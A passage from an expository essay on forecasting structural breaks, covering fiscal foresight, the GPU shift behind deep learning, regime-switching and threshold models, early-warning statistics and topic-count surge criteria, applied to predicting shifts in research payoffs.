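| 8 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

A forecaster who borrowed the 5.0 and 1.2 pair in 1984 would never have been more than 0.12 away from the curve later fitted to British data. With 7 and 0.8, the forecaster would have expected almost no adjustment in the first year, when savers in fact made more than half of it. The S-shape held in both countries, but only the first pair gave roughly the right speed. Nobody had to choose between the pairs in 1984, since Hendry and Ericsson's working paper dates from July 1990 and explains an adjustment that was already over.

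*The Predictive Failure of the Baba, Hendry and Starr Model of M1* (1998) reproduces the American model's original results but finds that the model breaks down completely over longer periods. The article attributes this partly to the learning adjustment, which seems to have made money demand look less sensitive to interest rates than it was. A curve's good fit to one episode is therefore weak evidence that it will fit the next.

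### Reactions before the official date

So far the date of the break has been the date of the law, but people can act on a law before it passes. *Fiscal Foresight and Information Flows* (Leeper, Walker and Yang, 2009) studies this for taxes. Governments take time to pass a tax change and more time to put it into effect, so taxpayers get clear signals about their future tax rates. Because of this fiscal foresight, taxpayers know something that an economist who looks only at current and past tax rates does not.

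Suppose a government announces a tax cut in January that takes effect in July. Firms postpone some production until the lower rate applies, so output falls from 100 to 98 in the meantime and then rises to 103. A model that dates the change to July estimates a gain of 5, but output is only 3 higher than it was before the announcement. The model also leaves out the first shift, which came six months before the tax cut took effect.

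The bias can go either way. Yang (2005) simulated a standard growth model in *Quantifying Tax Effects Under Policy Foresight* and found that foresight of a single quarter can substantially distort estimates of a tax's effects. Expected changes in capital and labour taxes had opposite effects on output before they came into force, so a forecaster cannot correct for foresight with one fixed adjustment. Leeper and colleagues found that estimates also depend on how the news reaches people, and that different assumptions about this could reconcile conflicting results in earlier studies.

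One remedy is to use a market price that already reflects the expected change. In the United States, interest on city and state bonds is usually free of federal income tax, while interest on federal Treasury bonds is not. If a Treasury bond yields 5% and a comparable city bond yields 4%, investors are behaving as if they expected a tax rate of 20%. If the city bond's yield falls to 3.5% while the Treasury's stays at 5%, the implied rate rises to 30%. In practice, differences in risk between the bonds make this measure less exact. When Leeper and colleagues added the gap between the two yields to their models, their estimates of the effects of expected taxes changed substantially.

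The British case also has several possible dates. According to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, a member asked the Chancellor in February 1984 to publish a letter he had recently sent to the banks proposing the composite rate. A minister refused, but the proposal was evidently no secret. The Chancellor gave the banks a year's notice at the time of the Budget, according to The Spectator (1985). The Act followed in July, and by February 1985 the banks had begun to comply. The scheme took effect on 6 April 1985, as a minister confirmed in Hansard.

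The learning curve starts in the quarter of the Act and gives zero weight to everything earlier, so it cannot capture a reaction to the letter or the Budget. The curve fitted to British data passes its halfway point in mid-1985, soon after the scheme took effect, so some of what looks like slow learning may have been savers and banks waiting for the rules to apply. The 2008 paper does not test this, because it fixes t* in advance and estimates only α and β.

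### Announced changes and research payoffs

Funding calls, data-access rules and benchmark retirements can also be announced with a date in advance. If they change research payoffs, the British lessons about size and timing would apply to them too.

The British records document one close parallel, the retirement of a measure. In the Treasury papers, officials explain that they examined the alternatives to M1 and concluded that M0, a narrower measure, was now the best available. The M1 series became unusable for the economists in 1989, when the Abbey National, a large building society (a mutual lender that took savings and made home loans), became a bank and its deposits suddenly counted as M1. The 2008 study therefore ends its data there. A model of M1 could fail that year even if people's demand for money had not changed.

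The research judge that Wen and colleagues trained on benchmark wins has a similar weakness. If a field retires a benchmark, the judge's labels still favour ideas that did well on it. If the retirement date were announced, the judge's trainers would know when to expect this, but not which ideas will do well on the replacement. Researchers who hear of the retirement early may also stop working on the old benchmark before the date, as taxpayers react before a tax changes.

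Adding the announced factor to the model does not solve the problem. In a simulation in their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues had a variable z begin to affect y in period 95, raising it by 4 on average, against noise with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who knew both the date and the strength of the effect made no systematic error. A model that had included z from the beginning missed by 4, the same as a model without it, because z had done nothing for 94 periods and its estimated weight was near zero. Re-estimating the model on the full history after the break hardly raised that weight, which came close to its true value only when estimated on the new periods alone. A judge trained on papers from before a new data rule would have the same difficulty, because its archive could describe every project's data in detail and still contain no example of the rule's effect.

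## New hardware as an advance signal

A new processor can change research payoffs because most machine-learning experiments spend their computing budget on a few kinds of operation, repeated billions of times. If the processor makes one of these operations cheaper, methods that rely on it can learn from more examples for the same money, and they may overtake methods that rely on other operations. Forecasters can learn when a processor will become available long before they know how large its effect will be.

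### When one method gains more than another

A central processor (CPU) works through varied instructions more or less in order. A graphics processor (GPU), originally made for drawing video games, does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits methods that multiply large tables of numbers, or matrices. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) timed the same methods on a two-core CPU and on NVIDIA's GTX 280 graphics card.

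Two of their networks learned patterns from unlabelled photographs. The dense network connects every input to every unit of the next layer. The patch network divides the image into overlapping patches and connects each patch to its own group of units. The table shows how long each took to process a million examples.

| | CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, 37 million parameters | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 times |
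| Patch network, 28 million parameters | 9 hours | 57 minutes | 9 times |

The patch network was almost three times as fast as the dense network on the CPU, but the dense network was about two and a half times as fast as the patch network on the GPU. The dense network needs a few operations on large matrices, which the GPU can split among its many cores, while the patch network needs many operations on small ones. The comparison is rough because the patch network also takes larger images, and the timings don't show which network would do better at a task. Still, someone who knew only that the GPU was fast could not have predicted that the order would reverse. A third method, sparse coding, which describes each image as a mixture of a few building blocks, ran only 5 to 15 times faster on the GPU.

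### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas have often succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, not because they were better than the alternatives. She calls this winning the hardware lottery.

Hooker's main example is deep networks, most parts of which existed by 1989. Backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust each connection in a network, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it twice. In 1989 a team combined it with deep convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. But it took about three decades for the field to widely accept deep networks. Hooker attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which fetch data from memory through a single channel. The large matrix multiplications in deep networks used up the CPUs' memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and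 processor.

If Hooker is right, a research direction can have a low payoff because of the machines available at the time. A research judge trained on results from the 1990s would have learned that deep networks perform worse than other methods, with no indication that this depended on running them on CPUs. With hardware data, the judge could have recognized when to distrust those results. However, large labelled image collections also arrived late, so hardware may explain less of the delay in deep networks' success than Hooker suggests. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

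Software can limit the use of an idea even when the chip could run it. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes this problem with capsule networks, image models meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs, because programmers had hand-tuned only a small set of standard GPU operations, which did not include the capsule operations.

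Tools that write such operations automatically did not solve the problem. In Barham and Isard's test on an ordinary convolution, the result could still be eight times too slow after an hour's search. One tool beat a hand-tuned program after about 17 minutes, but a whole model may need many such operations. The best capsule program they found used only standard operations and moved about a hundred times more data through memory than necessary.

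A poor benchmark result can come from a weak idea or a weak implementation, and a judge trained only on results can't tell which. Capsule networks might still have lost on better software.

### Graphics processors from 2006 to 2012

Before 2007, running a neural network on a GPU required rewriting it as a series of drawing operations. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) reports that a few groups did this with small networks and got modest speed-ups.

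On 8 November 2006, NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA, a system for programming its graphics cards in a version of the C language, and promised calculations up to 100 times faster. The first cards that supported it cost $449 and $599, and Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006) identified hardcore gamers as the initial target market. Military Aerospace's *New Nvidia computing architecture taps GPU, speeds data-intensive processing* (2006) listed data analysis, technical computing and data visualization as uses for CUDA. NVIDIA (2007) released a public test version in February 2007 and suggested using it for oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling.

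A reader at that point knew the date, the price and the maker's best-case speed. Neural networks were not among the suggested uses. Someone who read widely could have connected them to the hardware, since Hooker mentions essays from the 1980s that argued neural networks would need massive parallelism. But nobody had yet shown a large gain from running them on it.

In June 2009, Raina and colleagues reported using a GPU to cut the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. The networks they found in recent papers had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. In another test, the GPU ran convolutions more than 100 times faster than standard CPU programs. Convolution was central to the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, so the decisive speed-up was published more than three years earlier. Raina and colleagues argued only that larger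 models might perform much better, so evidence about accuracy was still missing.

Some of that evidence came in March 2010. Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain deep network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. The problem was nearly solved, and their error rate of 0.35% beat the previous record of 0.39% by only four digits in 10,000. Training took 114.5 hours on a GPU that ran the main calculations 40 times faster than a CPU, so a CPU would have needed about six months.

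In the same paper, Cireşan and colleagues came close to a hardware forecast. They wrote that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, that this might matter more than better algorithms, and that the approach held great promise for many visual problems. At those rates, a training run ten times too expensive in 2010 would become affordable in about three to five years. They did not say which problems the approach would solve, or when.

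In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported record results with convolutional networks on two harder sets of images, the object collections NORB and CIFAR10. It also described training large networks in days instead of months. The results were mixed evidence on whether learned features would displace hand-designed ones. On NORB, the network reached its record error rate of 2.53% only with an added layer of fixed, hand-designed filters. Without that layer its error was 4.71%, well above the earlier record of 2.87%. On CIFAR10 such filters made little or no difference, but those photographs are only 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes.

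Later in 2011 the group won a contest in recognizing traffic signs. Schmidhuber, who led the group, reports an error of 0.56% in his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), compared with 1.19% for people and about six times the group's error for the best method without neural networks. He records in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) that the group also won contests in 2012 in detecting dividing cells in large tissue images and in tracing the outlines of nerve cells. Schmidhuber is reporting on his own team, though other people ran the contests. The main evidence still missing was a result on a task with many classes.

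Another 2012 signal pointed to different hardware. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. Andrew Ng worked on both this project and the 2009 GPU paper. A reader could reasonably have concluded that large networks were promising but needed a data centre, and so were out of reach of most university groups. A year later, according to Hooker, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

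The network that won ImageNet on 30 September 2012 trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. If a CPU was 40 times slower than one card, as in the digit experiment, one CPU would have needed more than a year.

The CUDA announcement came almost six years before that date, the paper by Raina and colleagues more than three years before, and the 2011 object records about 20 months before. The lead time shrank as the evidence became more specific. A forecast in 2006 that GPUs would change image recognition would have been little more than a guess, while one in early 2011 would have been based on measured speeds and accuracies.

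### Parallel machines that changed little

The reasoning that works for GPUs in hindsight would have failed twenty years earlier. Hooker describes the 1985 Connection Machine, a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. A forecaster in 1985 who believed that neural networks needed parallel hardware could have pointed to the Connection Machine and wrongly predicted that research on them would soon pay off more.

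According to Hooker, the designers of these machines favoured logic programming in languages such as LISP and Prolog, which dominated artificial intelligence research at the time and suited neural networks poorly. Thinking Machines went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the American military research agency, ran out. Designers later built chips for neural networks, including an analogue chip in 1991, but each new version needed custom silicon, and too few people bought the chips to cover the cost. GPUs avoided this problem because gamers were already paying for their development.

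That difference was visible in 2006, so a careful forecaster could have used it by asking whether the new chip had a mass market and a usable programming language, as well as whether it suited the method. Such a checklist is easier to write once the winner is known. Hooker names six machines from the 1980s and 1990s that did not bring deep networks into wide use and one technology that did. A forecaster who treated each as a signal would have been right one time in seven, or about 14%. But Hooker chose the examples to illustrate her argument, so this figure does not estimate how often new hardware changes research payoffs.

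### A fourfold increase in memory bandwidth

A forecaster who knows what a method demands of a chip can sometimes calculate whether a new chip will change the ranking. Suppose that the time for one training step is

time = operations ÷ arithmetic speed + data moved ÷ memory bandwidth

The old chip does 1,000 billion operations per second and moves 100 gigabytes (GB) per second, about the rate that Raina and colleagues give for the GTX 280's main memory. The new chip does arithmetic at the same speed but moves 400 GB per second. Method A does a lot of arithmetic on little data, and method B does the reverse.

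| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per step | 800 billion | 200 billion |
| Data moved per step | 20 GB | 160 GB |
| Time at 100 GB per second | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.00 s | 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.80 s |
| Time at 200 GB per second | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90 s | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.00 s |
| Time at 400 GB per second | 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 s | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 s |

Method A is faster on the old chip and method B on the new one. They are equally fast at a bandwidth of about 233 GB per second, so merely doubling the old chip's bandwidth would not change the ranking. If both methods learn the same amount from each step, B's progress per hour rises from 56% of A's on the old chip to 142% on the new one. Many chips calculate and move data at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. On such chips, A takes 0.8 seconds per step on both old and new hardware, while B goes from 1.6 seconds to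 0.4, so the ranking still reverses.

A chip four times as fast at both arithmetic and moving data would cut the times to 0.25 and 0.45 seconds, so A would stay ahead. Progress that speeds up everything equally shortens computing time for all research without changing which direction yields the most. To forecast a change in that ranking, a judge has to look at which part of the chip improves most.

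As with the insolvent bank, the forecaster can calculate the threshold in advance. The result depends, however, on several things that an announcement of the new bandwidth leaves open:

- Software. If A's program already uses the chip fully, B's program must reach at least 62% of the new bandwidth to win. Capsule networks show how far a new kind of program can fall short.
- Price. If an hour on the new chip costs more than 1.67 times as much as an hour on the old one, running A on the old chip is still the cheapest choice.
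- Adoption. The payoff changes only for teams that can get the new chip, and others will find it hard to build on B's results until they have it too.
- Progress per step. If B needs over 42% more steps than A to reach the same accuracy, A remains faster.

The first and last of these depend on experiments with the method, and researchers may not be able to run them at full scale until they have the chip.

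### Roadmaps and chips built for existing methods

Chip makers often publish roadmaps that list planned processors with their expected dates and speeds. A roadmap could supply the date and the new bandwidth for a calculation like the one above. Insiders know sooner than the public, because chips take years to develop and companies guard their designs closely. According to Hooker's figures, a next-generation chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. Hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years.

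A chip maker's roadmap may be a worse signal of a shift today than it would have been in 2006. GPUs surprised the field partly because their designers had built them for something else, whereas many chip makers now design for deep networks. Hooker notes that a new chip is economically viable only if it stays in use for more than three years, so designers concentrate on methods that already have commercial users. Their plans are therefore partly a forecast that current methods will remain productive, and the new chips help make that forecast come true.

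Hooker's own forecast was of this kind. She expected the next few generations of chips or specialized software to support two ways of compressing networks that hardware in 2020 handled badly: removing individual connections, and storing different connections at different levels of precision. Researchers already agreed that these methods were useful, so she was predicting that hardware would meet a known demand.

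*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about current language models. Chip makers optimize for Transformers, which may hold back text diffusion, a rival approach that produces text by refining a noisy draft, even if it would be better in the long run. If so, a forecaster who sees that most planned chips are tuned for Transformers should lower the estimated chance of a shift to text diffusion, whatever its merits.

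Researchers can also use advance information about hardware to get ahead of a shift. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they anticipate new hardware, such as chips that skip the zeros in a matrix, and develop algorithms for it before it is widely available. This might also create demand for the hardware. The risk is that the hardware never becomes widely used, as happened with the Connection Machine, for which some researchers wrote neural-network software.

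No study appears to have used the hardware data available at some date to predict which methods would gain most, then checked the prediction against later results. One likely reason is the difficulty Hooker raises about the counterfactual, since few methods have had a fair trial on more than one kind of machine. Raina and colleagues' timings are close to the data such a study would need, but they cover a few methods on a single card and were measured after it went on sale.

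## Regime-switching models, leading indicators and warning statistics

A forecaster who has no specific cause to study, such as a new law or processor, can still treat breaks as recurring events and use earlier ones to estimate when the next is likely. This requires several earlier breaks of the same kind, a mechanism that stays the same from one to the next, and a long data series. Economists come closest to having all three when they study recessions.

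### Letting an indicator set the odds

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton modelled American output as switching between a regime of growth and a regime of decline, with a fixed chance of a switch in each period. *Regime-Switching Models* explains that economists cannot observe the regime, so they infer a probability for each one from the output figures. *Markov switching autoregression models*, a worked example for the statistics program statsmodels, applies Hamilton's model to quarterly figures from 1951 to 1984. Output grows by about 1.2% a quarter in one regime and shrinks by about 0.4% in the other, and the chance of a switch from growth to decline is 9.6% a quarter.

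That chance is the same after one quarter of growth as after ten, so it is a base rate and not a warning. Two 1994 papers, one by Diebold, Lee and Weinbach and the other by Andrew Filardo, let the chance depend on an indicator z, such as an index of statistics that tend to turn before output does. According to EViews' *User's Guide*, both used a logistic formula, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1:

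p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + b · z(t−1))])

If a = −4 and b = 1.5, the probability of a switch is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2%, when the indicator is 0. It rises to about 8% when the indicator is 1, 27% when it is 2, and 62% when it is 3. The same increase in the indicator therefore adds much more to the probability when a switch is already plausible than when it is remote.

These values are close to real ones. Estima, which publishes the statistics program RATS, warns that Filardo's 1994 results contain clear errors and that his data do not reproduce them. It re-estimated the model on a reconstructed data set of 514 months from 1948 to 1991 and found a = −4.37 and b = −1.71 for the switch from growth to decline. Here z is the previous month's percentage growth in a leading index, and the slope is negative because a falling index makes a recession more likely. The chance of a switch is 1.2% a month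 if the index is flat and 28% after a 2% fall. The statsmodels example gives nearly the same numbers.

The index adds information. If it had no effect, an improvement in fit as large as Estima's would turn up in only about one sample in 2,000. But the slope's 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to −2.7. With the constant held at −4.37, the chance of a switch after a 2% fall in the index could be anywhere from 5% to 73%. This much uncertainty remains after about 13 slumps, the number that Estima's fixed-probability version implies for those 514 months.

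The timing of the indicator also matters. Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, shows that the usual way of estimating these models is valid if the indicator adds no information about the current regime beyond what the output figures provide. Using last month's indicator often satisfies this condition, but the condition fails if output responds to the regime with a delay, since the regime may have changed before the indicator's date. Economists usually can't check whether the condition holds because the regime is hidden.

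Research would probably violate this condition. Benchmark results and preprints come out months after the work behind them, so a rising number of preprints on a method may mean that its payoff has already shifted. A judge who used that number as z would be nowcasting or detecting the shift.

The bigger obstacle is that machine learning has had very few shifts like the one in 2012. Economists who forecast banking and currency crises also have too few events in any single country, so they pool data from many countries, as Castle and colleagues describe. Someone judging research could pool many benchmarks and count each change in the leading kind of method as one event. But deep networks took the lead on many benchmarks within a few years of each other and for much the same reasons, so twenty such changes might provide little more evidence than one.

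When there is only one event to predict, almost any series that jumps at the same time can look like a good indicator. Castle and colleagues consider 100 observations of two unrelated series, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. In one period, both happen to jump, one by 5 and the other by 6. A regression of one series on the other then has an expected squared t-statistic of about 7.2, which corresponds to a t-statistic of 2.7. Analysts commonly take a value above 2 as evidence of a real link. Likewise, any series that happened to jump in 2012 would look like a predictor of the ImageNet result.

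In economics, where the data are much better, Castle and colleagues still call the history of leading indicators unimpressive, although they think indicators might do better at predicting breaks than at explaining ordinary variation. Switching models have forecast poorly even in simulations where a switching process generated the data.

### Crossing a threshold

In a switching model, the indicator changes only the probability of a new regime. In a threshold model, it determines the regime, as the value of its assets did for the insolvent bank. Many changes are more gradual than a bank closure, so economists also use a smooth-transition version:

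y(t) = β · x(t) + θ · x(t) · G(s(t)), with G(s) = 1 / (1 + exp[−γ(s − c)/σ])

The ordinary explanatory variables are x, the variable that drives the transition is s, the standard deviation of s is σ, the threshold is c, and γ sets the steepness. The weight G moves from 0 to 1 as s rises past c, so the effect of x moves from β to β + θ. If γ is 3, G is about 0.05 when s is one standard deviation below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold, and 0.95 one standard deviation above it.

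If s acts with a delay, a forecaster can see it cross the threshold and forecast the shift in y. Castle and colleagues point out that this works in principle, but that the forecaster also risks predicting too many breaks that never happen.

Castle and colleagues tested the idea on artificial series whose average shifted up once the previous value had passed a threshold, with γ set to 3. The shift was one, three or five times the standard deviation of the series. Breaks occurred 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, and each series had 100 or 1,000 observations. The researchers ran 1,000 replications, fitted a smooth-transition model to the series, and compared its forecasts with two benchmarks. One repeats the last value, and the other is a linear autoregression, which forecasts a constant plus a fixed fraction of the last value.

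The set-up favoured the smooth-transition model. The model had the same form as the process that generated the data, its estimation started from the true parameter values, and Castle and colleagues discarded runs in which the estimation did not converge. Even so, in forecasts from ordinary dates, it matched the benchmarks only when breaks were moderate in size and fairly frequent. When breaks were small, or large but rare, a linear model often forecast better.

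The smooth-transition model did better on forecasts made just before a break. On these it was considerably more accurate than both benchmarks in the middle of the range, but the benchmarks were again more accurate if breaks were large or frequent. Having 1,000 observations reduced these problems but did not remove them.

Rare breaks are hard to model partly because a series may contain too few of them. At a rate of 1% per observation, a series of 100 observations contains one break on average. If breaks arrive independently, 37% of such series contain none, and a model fitted to one of those can't locate the threshold because the series never crossed it.

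The 2012 shift was large and rare, one of the worst combinations in this experiment, and the ImageNet contest had produced only two yearly results before it. A leaderboard sampled monthly would take a little over eight years to yield 100 observations, and many would be identical because a record changes only when someone beats it.

There is also no reason to expect the threshold to stay the same. The number of labelled images at which deep networks overtook hand-designed features is specific to those two methods, so a judge who knew it exactly would still not know how much data a later method needs to overtake deep networks. Even in economics, where the same threshold might apply more than once, the 2011 chapter calls the forecasts of threshold models on real data uninspiring, though a few studies report better results.

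### Learning how often breaks come

A forecaster can also estimate how often breaks happen without identifying their cause. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, estimate how long past regimes lasted and how much they differed, and assume that any new regime will come from the same distribution as the past ones. Their forecast averages the predictions for the current regime and for those that might replace it, weighting the current regime by its chance of surviving until the forecast date.

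They applied the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills and found six breaks in the 606 months from July 1947 to December 1997. From that count alone, a forecaster would put the chance of a break at about 1% for the next month, 11% for the next year and 45% for the next five years. With so few breaks, their frequency remains uncertain. The fitted model implies an average chance of 2.8% a month that a new regime will begin.

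The same calculation works for research payoffs. Suppose a research direction has a payoff of 10 now, has breaks as often as the Treasury bill rate, and would have an average payoff of 4 after a break. Its expected payoff five years from now is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 4, or 7.3. This calculation does not predict any particular shift, but it is useful for deciding whether to start a five-year programme.

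Pesaran and colleagues tested their method by forecasting interest rates for the 60 months from January 1998 to December 2002, using only data up to December 1997. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, against 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that don't allow for future breaks. Interest rates fell steeply after 2000, probably because of a new break. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the extreme tails of the no-break forecast about two thirds of the time, but never in those of the forecast that allowed for breaks.

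This is a good result, but all 60 forecasts start from the same date and a single fall in rates explains much of the difference, so it is closer to one success than to 60. Luck may also have helped, because the average past regime implies a long-run interest rate of about 3.4%, below the rate at the end of 1997, so allowing for breaks pulled the forecasts down. If rates had risen, the method might have looked worse than the other methods.

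The method treats each regime as new, whereas Hamilton's recession model assumes that the economy returns to regimes it has been in before. Treating each regime as new seems more appropriate for research, since image recognition, for example, has not returned to hand-designed features. Pesaran and colleagues note that wrongly assuming that regimes recur makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however much data the forecaster collects.

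The method needs a list of past shifts in research payoffs, with their dates and sizes, that also includes the directions in which nothing happened. The topic counts by Khanbayov and Kurban come close, but they record surges in popularity. A similar list for payoffs would give anyone judging a warning sign the base rate it has to improve on. Pesaran and colleagues also suggest letting the chance of a break depend on outside variables, such as the likelihood of an oil price shock, which would again require a good indicator.

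### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists often want to warn of a collapse in a lake or fishery that has never collapsed before, so they have no earlier breaks to learn from. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how ecologists might instead look for warning signs in the system's ordinary fluctuations. Scheffer's group studies critical transitions, in which a gradually changing system reaches a tipping point and moves abruptly to a different stable state.

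A stable system recovers from small disturbances. As it approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it weaken and each recovery takes longer, which is known as critical slowing down. *Hidden early-warning signals in scale-free networks* describes two consequences: successive observations become more alike, and the system drifts more widely. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* gives the standard equation for this:

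dx = −αx dt + σ dW

Here x is the distance from the stable state, α is the rate at which the system returns to it, and σ dW stands for random shocks of typical size σ. The variance of x is σ²/(2α), and the autocorrelation, the correlation between values one period apart, is exp(−α). Both rise as α falls towards zero. The table shows three cases with σ = 1. The last column is the typical error, as a share of the true value, in estimating the variance from 50 observations.

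| Return rate α | Periods to recover halfway | Variance | Autocorrelation | Error in estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 62% |

When α is 0.1, 90% of a shock's effect remains one period later, so shocks accumulate and the system wanders. The warning is also harder to measure, because each observation largely repeats the one before it, and 50 of them contain less information than they would in a system that recovers quickly. The formulas hold only if the system approaches the tipping point much more slowly than it recovers from shocks.

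Warning statistics can need decades of data. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates how much is needed for the system of currents that carries warm surface water north through the Atlantic. With a 50-year window of data, a rise in variance becomes detectable only once the system is some way towards its tipping point. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that stage would take a window of about 75 years. Very close to the tipping point, a random fluctuation would on average push the system over in less time than the window covers.

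*Probabilistic early warning signals* mentions sudden shifts in forests, shallow lakes, fish populations and human gut bacteria, and calls such transitions notoriously difficult to predict. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, adds rangelands that turn to desert and coral reefs that die off, and still describes predicting such changes as a major challenge for science. The warning statistics have succeeded on some real data, but *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* concludes that a given indicator typically works well for some systems and poorly for others.

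Financial crashes seem to be one of the cases where warning statistics work poorly. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* finds that markets do not recover more slowly before a meltdown, although their variability may rise. The variance, σ²/(2α), rises when shocks get larger as well as when recovery slows. Only slower recovery raises the autocorrelation, so a forecaster who watches the variance alone can't tell a system near its tipping point from a stable one hit by larger shocks.

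### Lakes chosen because they collapsed

Much of the evidence for warning statistics comes from historical collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare relying on this evidence to the reasoning in a California criminal case that the state's Supreme Court reversed in 1968. The prosecution argued that an innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description, and the lower courts concluded that the man who matched was very unlikely to be innocent. But if one person in a million matches and ten million people could have committed the crime, about ten of them match.

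The equivalent mistake is to infer "rising variance means a collapse is probable" from "most collapses had rising variance beforehand". The second claim is about collapses only, while the first also depends on how often variance rises in systems that don't collapse, and a collection of collapses doesn't include those systems.

Selection can even create a warning sign where none exists. Imagine 1,000 identical lakes, none moving towards a tipping point, of which 20 tip by chance alone in some decade. To tip, each of the 20 had to go through an unusually large run of shocks in the same direction, which looks like rising variance in the record. Someone who studies only those 20 will find a warning before nearly every collapse, although all the lakes faced the same risk throughout. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013), shows that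 any large deviation can mislead in this way, including one from which the system recovers.

Even with an unbiased sample, an alarm that goes off at a small rise in variance will catch most collapses but raise many false alarms, while a stricter alarm will raise fewer false alarms but miss more collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, plot this trade-off as a curve for each data set before relying on a warning. They found that reliable detection can be difficult even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a critical transition.

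Choosing what to measure is also difficult. *Time scale of resilience loss* notes that only some of a lake's variables are related to an algal bloom. Salinity, for example, has little to do with a bloom, so it should not slow down beforehand. An analyst who tries many variables, statistics and time scales can get contradictory answers, and one who already knows that the lake changed may favor the answers that fit.

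A study of the 2012 and 2017 shifts in machine learning would start from a similarly selected sample. A finding that contest results became more erratic before 2012 would mean little without a comparison with contests in which the leading method stayed in place.

It is also unclear which quantity to measure. The theory needs one that returns to a stable level after a disturbance, but a benchmark record moves in only one direction. The share of papers that use an established method is a better candidate, since textbooks, software and reviewers who know the method may help it recover from a challenge. However, that share measures popularity rather than payoff. Popularity data also come in longer series, which may be part of the appeal of a proposal to compute these statistics from paper abstracts.

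A shift in payoffs may not involve any loss of stability. British savers' habits had no reason to become unstable before the 1984 tax change, which came from outside. Likewise, the best ImageNet error rate for hand-designed features hardly changed from 2011 to 2012, when deep networks overtook them, so anyone looking for signs of instability in the old approach would have found little.

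## Warning signs in topic counts and abstracts

Publication records cover hundreds of research topics, including many in which nothing dramatic happened, so researchers looking for warning signs can count false alarms as well as hits. This is not possible with a collection made up only of lakes that collapsed. The records directly measure a topic's popularity, so inferring its payoff takes a further step.

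### Before a topic has a name

Nobody can count the papers on a topic until the topic has a name. Angelo Salatino's thesis, *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019), looks for earlier traces in the established areas that give rise to a new topic. It continues work he published with Osborne and Motta in 2017, and uses a network that links topics appearing in the same papers. If papers suddenly combine topics that had little to do with each other, a few researchers may be opening up a new area.

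For each new topic, Salatino examined the part of the network around its parent areas in the years before the topic appeared. He measured how fast collaboration among these areas was growing and how densely they were connected, then compared the figures with those for established topics.

The comparison can show that new topics have unusually busy parent topics, but not how often busy parents produce a new topic. Estimating that rate requires data on areas that began to combine and then produced nothing, but the control group consists of established topics. Inferring the rate from this comparison would be the prosecutor's fallacy again, and avoiding it requires testing every topic, whatever became of it.

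### Four criteria for a surge

Khanbayov and Kurban ran such a test on 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025: ACL for language processing, CVPR for computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. They used a program to extract key phrases from each paper's title and keywords, then merged different wordings of the same phrase.

They began with five topics that had surged: Transformers, diffusion models, large language models, neural radiance fields (NeRF) and 3D Gaussian splatting. The last two are ways of reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs. One to three years, and about two on average, separated each topic's first appearance at scale from its surge across several conferences. From these cases they derived four criteria:

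1. Recency. The topic first reached three papers a year within the preceding three years.
2. Acceleration. Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. Spread. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. Size. It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

A topic with 3 papers in 2020, 8 in 2021 and 20 in 2022, spread over three conferences, would meet all four in 2022.

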